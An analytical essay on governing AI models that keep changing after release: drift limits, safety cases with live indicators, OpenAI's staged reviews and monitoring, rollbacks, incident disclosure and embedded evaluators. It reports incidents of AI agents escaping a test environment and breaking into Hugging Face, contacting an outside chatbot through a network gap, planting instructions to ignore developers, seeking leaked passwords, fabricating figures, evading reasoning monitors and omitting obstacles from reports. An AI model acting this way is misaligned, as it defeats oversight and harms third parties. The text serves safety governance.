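In his January essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Barez proposes limiting drift by requiring a deployed model to stay within a measurable distance of the version that testers assessed. If it moves too far, a new assessment is due automatically. Choosing the distance is difficult because the change in a model's weights is easy to calculate but a poor guide to behaviour. GPT-6 Astra, for example, made a small model much better at mathematics by changing a tiny fraction of its weights.

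Developers already use a limit of this kind when they train large language models. In reinforcement learning, they often subtract a penalty from the reward when the model moves away from a reference version:

adjusted reward = reward − β × ln(p_new / p_ref)

Here p_new and p_ref are the probabilities that the new and reference versions give to the same answer, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty discourages large changes on average, but it can miss a complete change on a rare subject. Suppose one request in 10,000 asks for malware, and the model goes from complying with 1 per cent of these requests to complying with all of them. The logarithm for those requests is ln(100), or about 4.6, but they add less than 0.0005 to the average over all requests. A drift limit therefore needs separate measurements for dangerous requests. Richter and colleagues have tried a behavioural test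 with a set tolerance on open language models, but no frontier developer is publicly known to use such a test to decide when a full assessment is due.

Barez's second proposal is to divide a model into stable components, which would hold its safety behaviour, and "plastic" ones, which would learn from use. Developers of large language models routinely do something like the plastic part when they freeze the original weights and train a small set of additional ones, called an adapter. But the adapter changes what the whole model computes, so a safety component can lose its effect on the answers even if it is frozen. Developers already use a more practical version of the idea, which is to keep a fixed filter outside the model. As of January, Barez considered none of his proposals fully developed.

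Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest "contractive" update rules, which would make a model's long-run behaviour more predictable. An update rule is contractive if two copies of the model that receive the same experience always end up closer together than they started. If each update shrinks the gap by at least 10 per cent, less than 1 per cent of the original gap remains after 44 updates.

Copies with different users would still diverge, but only up to a limit. If different experiences add at most δ to the gap at each update, and the update keeps a fraction c of the existing gap, two copies that start out identical can never be further apart than δ / (1 − c). If c is 0.9, the limit is ten times δ. A developer could then test a moderate number of copies and learn something about the rest. However, the rule only keeps the copies similar, and they could all develop the same bad habit. Pacchiardi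 and colleagues report no trial of this approach on large language models, and ordinary neural network training does not guarantee such a limit.

They also propose gated adaptation, which stops a system from accumulating experience beyond the point where its developer can reliably forecast its behaviour. If forecasts of the coding assistant's behaviour were accurate for 30 sessions, a gate might pause its learning after 30 until someone had measured its behaviour again. A related "circuit-breaker" would pause or undo learning when a monitor could no longer track the system.

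Simpler gates exist for large language models. Cursor, for example, releases a new Composer model only if its tests show no significant regressions. But that gate checks a finished version, while the one Pacchiardi and colleagues describe depends on a forecast, and they report no trial of it. Gates could also cause substantial delays. In Ma and Wu's experiments with simulated robots, even the better of two gates blocked most chances to improve.

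### How far the comparison with medical devices goes

A device maker usually knows what counts as an error, such as an alarm that does not sound when a patient becomes unstable, or software that misses a disease shown on a scan. The FDA also requires every change under a plan to keep the device within its intended use. People use ChatGPT for almost anything, so no plan could list all its uses, and many of them have no agreed correct answer. The six limits in the coding assistant's plan cover only a small part of what that product does, though it is narrower than ChatGPT.

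Medical devices also attract fewer attackers. The FDA asks manufacturers how they will keep malicious data out of training, but few people have a reason to make a lung scanner miss a disease. A coding assistant that can write malware does attract attackers. If the plan were public, they would know which data the developer trains on and which behaviours the developer measures. They could then create accounts and accept or reject suggestions in patterns designed to change the model without breaching a limit. A developer can keep its test prompts and some of its data rules secret, but outsiders could then check less of the plan.

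Unexpected abilities are probably the most serious difficulty. In the FDA's example, the alarm software learned to predict emergencies, and its maker needed the new application when it wanted to claim that use. A dangerous ability in a general-purpose model matters whether or not the developer advertises it, and may go unnoticed for longer. If the assistant gets better at programming, it could also get better at attacking computer systems in a way that the vulnerability test does not measure.

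Finally, the FDA can refuse a plan. Neither the EU's AI Act nor California's SB 53 requires a regulator to approve a general-purpose model before release, so a frontier developer would currently approve its own plan. It would have an interest in setting wide limits and describing them as narrow.

The best reply to these objections is that a plan only has to identify a class of updates so restricted that the last full assessment is still good evidence, and require a new assessment for everything else. It does not have to predict everything a model might do. The coding assistant's plan allows one kind of training on two kinds of data for six months, which is much narrower than approving "improvements to the assistant" and closer to what the FDA accepts. Without a plan, developers are also unlikely to do a full assessment of every weekly version. They will more likely decide case by case whether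 an update matters, often when the product is ready to launch. Limits they had set in advance would be harder to adjust to suit a particular release.

This reply is convincing for a model well below every capability threshold. An unforeseen gain would have to be large to make such a model dangerous, and the developer can test a deliberately stronger version to see how far below the thresholds the model is. The reply is much less convincing for a model such as the ChatGPT variant of GPT-6.2, which OpenAI already places at Critical for cybersecurity. OpenAI relies on safeguards for that model, and a change that made it refuse slightly less often or opened a new way round a filter could do serious harm. A cautious plan might allow changes that correct the model's tone or strengthen its refusals, provided the developer checks the safeguards each time, but no training meant to make it more capable.

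## Safety cases, monitoring and reporting that continue after release

A developer can still be following an approved plan after the reasons for approving it have stopped being true. The coding assistant's developer, for example, might have relied on a filter that catches most of the malware the model writes. If the filter gets worse in April, somebody has to notice, work out what else depended on it, and decide whether the assistant can stay on sale.

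Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries used safety cases long before AI developers did, usually for systems that change slowly. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommended them to AI developers but left open when and how to update them after deployment.

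### Claims tied to live measurements

In *Dynamic Safety Cases for Frontier AI* (2024), Cârlan and colleagues proposed attaching performance indicators to the claims in a safety case. They borrowed the idea from UL 4600, a safety standard for self-driving cars that recommends this practice. An indicator is a measurement with a limit. If the measurement crosses the limit, the claim it supports is in doubt, and so is every conclusion that rests on that claim. Software can trace these connections, and people then redo the affected parts of the argument. Cârlan and colleagues applied the idea to a template for arguing that a model does not make cyberattacks much easier.

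A dynamic safety case lets engineers look up which claim a number was evidence for when that number changes, whereas an ordinary dashboard shows only the change.

The method works only for claims that somebody wrote down. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy when it updated GPT-4o, so automatically linking its tests to its release decision would not have changed that decision. Cârlan and colleagues accept that the first version of the argument still has to be right, especially for the most severe risks.

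### From a failed indicator to a new decision

Suppose the developer of the coding assistant argues in January that selling it does not significantly raise the risk of serious cyberattacks. Three claims support this conclusion, and each has its own indicator. All the numbers are invented.

| Claim | Indicator | January | Limit | Mid-April |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant lacks the skill to carry out a serious attack | Known vulnerabilities it can exploit | 12% | Below 20% | 13% |
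| Users rarely get malware from it | Malware requests that produce a harmful answer the filter misses | 0.1% | Below 0.2% | 0.36% |
| The developer quickly blocks people who keep trying | Test accounts blocked within a day | 38 of 40 | At least 36 of 40 | Not yet retested |

The second indicator combines two measurements. In January the model complied with 1 per cent of malware requests and the filter missed 10 per cent of the harmful answers, so 0.1 per cent of requests succeeded. By mid-April, the model has learned from programmers' reactions to split its code into several short files. It complies with 1.2 per cent of malware requests, which is still under the 2 per cent limit in its update plan. But the developer built the filter around January's answers, and it now misses 30 per cent of harmful answers, so 0.36 per cent of requests succeed.

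Measuring the two parts separately makes the change much easier to detect. By the formula used earlier for comparing refusal rates, the developer would need about 5,300 requests per version to distinguish combined rates of 0.1 and 0.36 per cent directly. It needs only about 60 harmful answers per version to distinguish a filter that misses 10 per cent from one that misses 30. But multiplying the two rates assumes that the filter misses real answers as often as test answers. A well-disguised request might get past both the model and the filter, so the developer should sometimes measure the combined rate too.

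The second claim has now failed. The third is also in doubt, although nobody has found anything wrong with it, because the developer uses the filter's alerts to find repeat offenders. The first claim does not depend on the filter, so the vulnerability tests are still valid.

The developer has authorised one manager to withdraw a version without a meeting. She restores the March version, whose answers the filter handles well. Engineers then retrain the filter on April's answers until it misses 12 per cent, which brings the combined rate down to 0.14 per cent. They repeat the exercise with the test accounts and block 37 of 40 within a day. The April version goes back on sale, and the safety case now requires the developer to test the filter on each new version's answers before release.

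### OpenAI's pauses and its documents for training

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold when it announced the pause on 18 August, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). The company was doing smaller runs first to see how the model behaved, check the safeguards and gather more evidence that the model was aligned, meaning that it acted as its developers intended.

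OpenAI then proposed making such evidence a standing requirement. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Full safety cases remain "an aspirational north star", because each new level of capability brings complications that make them harder to build than in aviation or nuclear power.

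Some of OpenAI's guidelines resemble the method of Cârlan and colleagues. Developers should track how often a model recognises that it is being tested, as a live indicator, and set thresholds that block further progress, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. OpenAI also wants developers to hide a model's written reasoning from the automated graders that score it, because training could otherwise teach the model to disguise its reasoning. Developers should also store agents' transcripts where nobody can alter them.

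These guidelines cover reinforcement learning only. They do not cover internal or external deployment, which OpenAI addressed in November.

### What a model has to pass at each stage

The safety reviews in OpenAI's November scheme cover three stages. In research, staff train and test the model in isolation. In internal deployment, employees use it for real work, with access to the internet and the company's source code and Slack messages. In external deployment, customers get access to it. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes the evidence for each step.

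| Step | Evidence and safeguards | Main protections afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| During research | Tests of how easy the model is to monitor | Isolation and monitoring |
| Research to internal use | Tests of alignment and ease of monitoring; replays of earlier coding work; misuse filters set up as for the public | Alignment, filters and monitoring |
| Internal to external use | More alignment and safety tests; automated attacks on the most advanced models; outside testing of the most capable; a review of warnings from internal use | Alignment, filters and investigations of misuse |

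A model is easier to monitor if, for example, it writes down its intention to cheat before it cheats. OpenAI relies more on isolation early on because it does not think alignment alone can yet prevent harm during training. Isolation becomes less useful once a model has to do real work.

The Safety Advisory Group may examine the decision at any stage, and a committee of OpenAI's board provides oversight.

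The middle stage has already been useful. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes giving some employees a model trained to work on one problem for a long time. The model failed in new ways that the tests before deployment had missed, and OpenAI paused access. It turned the failures into new tests, improved the model's training and built a monitor that follows a whole session, because a series of harmless-looking steps can together bypass a restriction. OpenAI then tried the monitor on a small set of past sessions in which the model had misbehaved.

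That monitor can pause a session for the user to review, and the user can let the model continue if the alarm seems false. The person deciding is therefore someone who wants the task finished. This may work well for an employee whose own files are at risk, but it would be a poor rule for a customer who was trying to misuse the model.

### How much OpenAI monitors, and how fast

OpenAI's August rule on monitoring models at least as capable as Sol also covered evaluations with tools, and for Astra it covered all work with tools. By October, OpenAI was monitoring every frontier reinforcement learning run and evaluation, as well as employees' use of Codex, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. By November, OpenAI was monitoring all internal use of frontier models with tools and most other use inside and outside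 the company, 日本時事新聞 reports.

Small classifiers monitor the model's internal activity at every word fragment it produces. If they find a suspicious pattern, other models examine the reasoning and tool use, and an automated investigator can review the whole transcript before a person gets involved. According to Help Net Security, this takes extra computing power equal to an estimated 20 per cent of what the monitored models use to generate their output. A company that spends heavily on training can afford this, but the cost is permanent, and a competitor that skips the monitoring saves the money.

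OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising. If a critical security boundary has likely been breached, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If both steps take the full 30 minutes, a model can continue the activity for an hour.

This arrangement was tested on 20 September, when an agent in training found a gap in the network settings and sent a question to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later, but according to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI did not stop the job until about two and a half hours after that. Either the responders took longer than the August rule allows or they did not think the rule applied. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October to find the cause.

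OpenAI also replayed the records of the July attack through the new monitoring system. The system raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents had escaped, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but the replay was an easy test because OpenAI had built the system after studying that attack. The September incident is better evidence because nobody knew about the gap in advance.

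### When an alarm comes too late

Monitoring finds harm after it has begun, which is one objection to relying on it. In the worked example, if users send 1,000 malware requests a day and the developer checks the filter once a week, the April version could give 25 harmful answers before anyone noticed, compared with 7 in an ordinary week.

How much a delay in detection matters depends on how the harm happens. An agent that breaks into another company's computers needs many steps, so an alarm after half an hour can prevent most of the damage. But if a model explains how to overcome an obstacle in making a pathogen, the user has the explanation as soon as it appears on the screen. A safety case for biology therefore has to depend mainly on filters that block an answer before delivery, and use monitoring to find weaknesses in them. Later investigation is more useful against repeated misuse. For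 instance, OpenAI can combine information from several accounts and discover that someone has split a dangerous project into innocent-looking questions.

A monitor may also work on one version and fail on the next. According to the system card quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra was sometimes better in tests than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read its reasoning, and it showed more signs of recognising that it was being tested. Mowshowitz expects this kind of monitoring to lose most of its value soon, but grants that monitors can still catch particular attempts at sabotage when they have access to both the reasoning and the actions.

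An update can break the monitor, so the remedy is to test the monitor on every new version. Classifiers that read internal activity probably need the most attention, since new training can change the patterns they detect. Monitors that track actions should remain more reliable across updates. If an agent uploads a confidential file to a public website, the network record looks much the same whichever version did it. OpenAI tests how easy its models are to monitor before release, and outsiders know about Astra's evasiveness because the company published the result. The test informed OpenAI's decision but did not stop it from releasing the model.

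### Updates to a model already on sale

Reviews in OpenAI's scheme take place when a model moves from one stage to another. A new version of ChatGPT's model presumably goes through research and internal use before customers get it, and would undergo both reviews if OpenAI treats it as a separate model. Loosening a filter or adding a tool to a model already on sale doesn't move the model to another stage. As 日本時事新聞 describes the scheme, OpenAI has no further review for repeated changes within the external stage.

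Other rules fill part of the gap. The Preparedness Framework covers changed conditions of use if they make the old reports inapplicable. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework says risk assessment "may" take place throughout a model's life, including after deployment, using monitoring data and investigations of serious incidents, but it doesn't require this. A simple way to make the November scheme stricter would be to add a fourth occasion for review, whenever a change affects a claim that the last external review relied on. Loosening a malware filter would always trigger this review, but adding a calendar tool rarely would.

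The GPT-6.2 models show why the review has to look at behaviour as well as capability. Before their release, OpenAI found that they had become easier to jailbreak, and it adjusted which high-risk requests they refused. They were also more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. Such omissions directly affect monitoring, because people use a model's own account to decide what to check.

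OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a method that would suit frequent updates. OpenAI takes real conversations, removes identifying details and has different models continue from the same point. For tasks that need tools, another language model simulates the tools' responses using the original records. The developer can then compare January's version with April's on identical tasks, without mistaking a change in users' requests for a change in the model.

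Models may notice inconsistencies in the imitated replies and realise that the situation is artificial. OpenAI found that models which often reason about how a test works respected warnings more often in real use than in similar tests. However, the models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so comparing versions in tests is often enough to decide whether an update has made things worse. OpenAI cautions that evidence good enough for one generation of models may not be good enough for the next.

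### Reports every few months

Anthropic's periodic Risk Reports apply the same idea with less frequent updates, and a reader with two of them can compare their arguments claim by claim. To follow changes between reports, the reader would also need to know which versions went on sale, when Anthropic changed a filter, and which old test results it reused.

Outside review of these reports began with a pilot. In October 2025, Anthropic published a report on the risk that Claude Opus 4 might sabotage the company's work, and judged that risk very low but not completely negligible. METR reviewed the report and agreed with the conclusion, but not with every step of the argument. A weak step that was unnecessary for Opus 4, because other evidence was strong enough, may be essential for a more capable successor. A reviewer who endorsed only the conclusion would not have warned of that weakness.

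Periodic reports are useful because somebody has to review the whole safety case at once. A developer that only repairs a claim when its indicator moves could miss that several claims have each become slightly weaker. But periodic reports are too slow to protect anyone from a particular update, so developers also need live indicators between reports and a record of what changed.

### Update logs and staged rollout

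A developer can trace a fault to its cause only if it knows exactly what was running when the fault appeared. A useful version identifier would cover the weights, the system prompt, the tools, the filters, the reasoning budget and the rules for routing requests.

An entry in the coding assistant's update log might read: "Version 14, released to 5 per cent of users from 9:00 on 12 April; new weights, same prompt and filter; compared with the January baseline and version 13; affects the claim that users rarely get malware; approved by the head of safety." An investigator could use such a log to list every change in the week before a fault, and an auditor could check whether each change had received the tests it needed. The log could also be kept in the write-once storage that OpenAI recommends for agents' transcripts, so that a developer could not alter it after an incident.

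Developers have reasons not to publish every detail of a change. For example, someone blocked by a filter could read that it has since been loosened and try again. A developer could leave such details out of a public log while still telling customers that something changed, and let a regulator see the full version.

The 5 per cent release in the example is a staged rollout. The developer gives a new version to a few users, watches the indicators, and extends the release if they look normal. This limits how many people a bad update affects and works well for finding common faults, but it is slow to find rare ones. If users send 1,000 malware requests a day, a rollout to 1 per cent of them produces about ten a day. Collecting the 2,300 requests needed to detect a rise in compliance from 1 to 2 per cent would take about 230 days. The developer therefore has to send its own test requests.

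Internal deployment is also a staged rollout, with employees as the first users. They can report subtle failures better than most customers can, but they use the model for their own kind of work. OpenAI acknowledges that what it learns from its researchers may not apply elsewhere.

### Who decides to go back

A rollback is quick only if the developer has decided in advance which version to restore, what evidence is enough to justify it, and who can give the order. In research, OpenAI can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. Stopping the job on 20 September took about two and a half hours, so almost all of the delay must have come from people working out what had happened and what to do.

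It helps to name one person and a backup, and to state that they may order a rollback on incomplete evidence, since an unnecessary rollback of the coding assistant would inconvenience programmers for a day. Neither should be the manager who approved the release, because rolling back means admitting a mistake. People outside the product team should also have to agree before the withdrawn version returns, as in the plan described earlier.

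Restoring the old weights does not always restore the old behaviour. If the faulty version wrote notes into users' stored memories, the restored version will read them. Notes alone were enough to remove much of the Qwen coding agent's tendency to refuse, so a rollback may have to include the memory store, and the developer needs dated copies of it. The old version also has to work with the current filters and tools. In the worked example, the manager could go back to March's model because the filter that suited it was still in place.

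A rollback also cannot recall weights that a developer has published. Anyone who downloaded them can keep using them, remove the refusals and ignore every later correction. Before publishing weights, a developer therefore has to show that the model would be acceptably safe with its safeguards removed and with whatever further training outsiders could give it. Theft creates the same problem for a closed model, which is one reason frameworks include protections for the weights even when the product is easy to withdraw.

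### Reporting what went wrong

Incidents, including those that hurt no one, are evidence about the safety case. Fried and Sabin (2026) report in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that OpenAI disclosed the six on 16 September, along with a new procedure for reporting others. One unreleased model related to Astra had put instructions to ignore developers' messages into its own summaries of earlier work, and OpenAI found 27 affected summaries. Another model looked for leaked passwords for online services and then made up earnings figures that it could not find.

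Any employee can now report a suspected case. OpenAI aims to publish a case within six business days if it is ready to disclose, or within twelve if it needs a minor investigation. Complicated cases, generally those that involve other organisations, take longer. An employee who disagrees with a decision not to publish can appeal. According to the November account, the Safety Advisory Group settles such disagreements.

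The earliest of the six incidents happened in October 2025, about eleven months before the public learned of it. The new deadlines would greatly shorten that delay, but they are voluntary, and legal or security obligations can postpone publication. OpenAI also decides which track each case belongs to. Kai Chen, who leads research on its alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that the industry has no shared standard for what to disclose.

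SB 53 requires frontier developers to report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and to alert an authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Many of the September cases would probably fall below this legal threshold, but they still matter to anyone who maintains a safety case. A model that hides its mistakes in training weakens every claim that depends on what it reports, even if it has not yet harmed anybody. Incident reports therefore need to identify the model version, so that others can tell whether they are using the one that failed.

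### Evaluators inside the companies

Nearly all the evidence described so far comes from the developer, which chooses the claims, runs the tests, sets the limits and reviews the alarms. Even an honest company can overlook problems it would prefer not to find, and OpenAI has already underestimated one of its own models.

In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with employee-like access, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same. OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. These organisations can see model checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each evaluation needs, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

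| Assessor | What it will examine |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it |
| METR | Alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run |
| Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests after post-training |
| Goodfire | Models' internal activity during training |

Apollo's work resembles an outside check of a small safety case. Six people will spend four months examining four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not a finding because it is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how any removal affects its conclusions.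 Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes these terms and approves of the choice of claims, but argues that the pilot falls well short of Altman's promise.

Another critic, Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, objects that the assessors have narrow tasks, that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's Slack. Apollo's assessors have to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee who approaches them but is not on an approved list. In *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, HeadTopics' copy of an NPR report, OpenAI responds that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to others, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

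The restriction on conversations seems the most serious, because employees can mention doubts about a test that a document might only record as having taken place. Apollo may publish what it learns from these conversations only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can still say so, which makes it harder for OpenAI to hide a disagreement completely.

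Anthropic's programme is less well documented in public. In a second essay, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for laws that would require independent evaluators and testing, and let authorities block releases that posed unacceptable risks. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security* reported on 1 December that Anthropic had moved the start of its next model's initial training from November to January to improve security and alignment. Anthropic now also waits 14 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

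Outside pressure also comes from the courts. California has sued OpenAI, and its attorney general alleges that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. A complete incident log, open to an independent evaluator, would make that number much easier to check.

When a model keeps changing, its evaluators also need to stay or come back. OpenAI's first assessments focus on training and internal use, and the company describes them as a first phase, with longer engagements to follow. At the pace of autumn 2026, the model in ordinary ChatGPT would change about twice during Apollo's four-month engagement, and someone would at least need to check that Apollo's four claims still applied to each new version.
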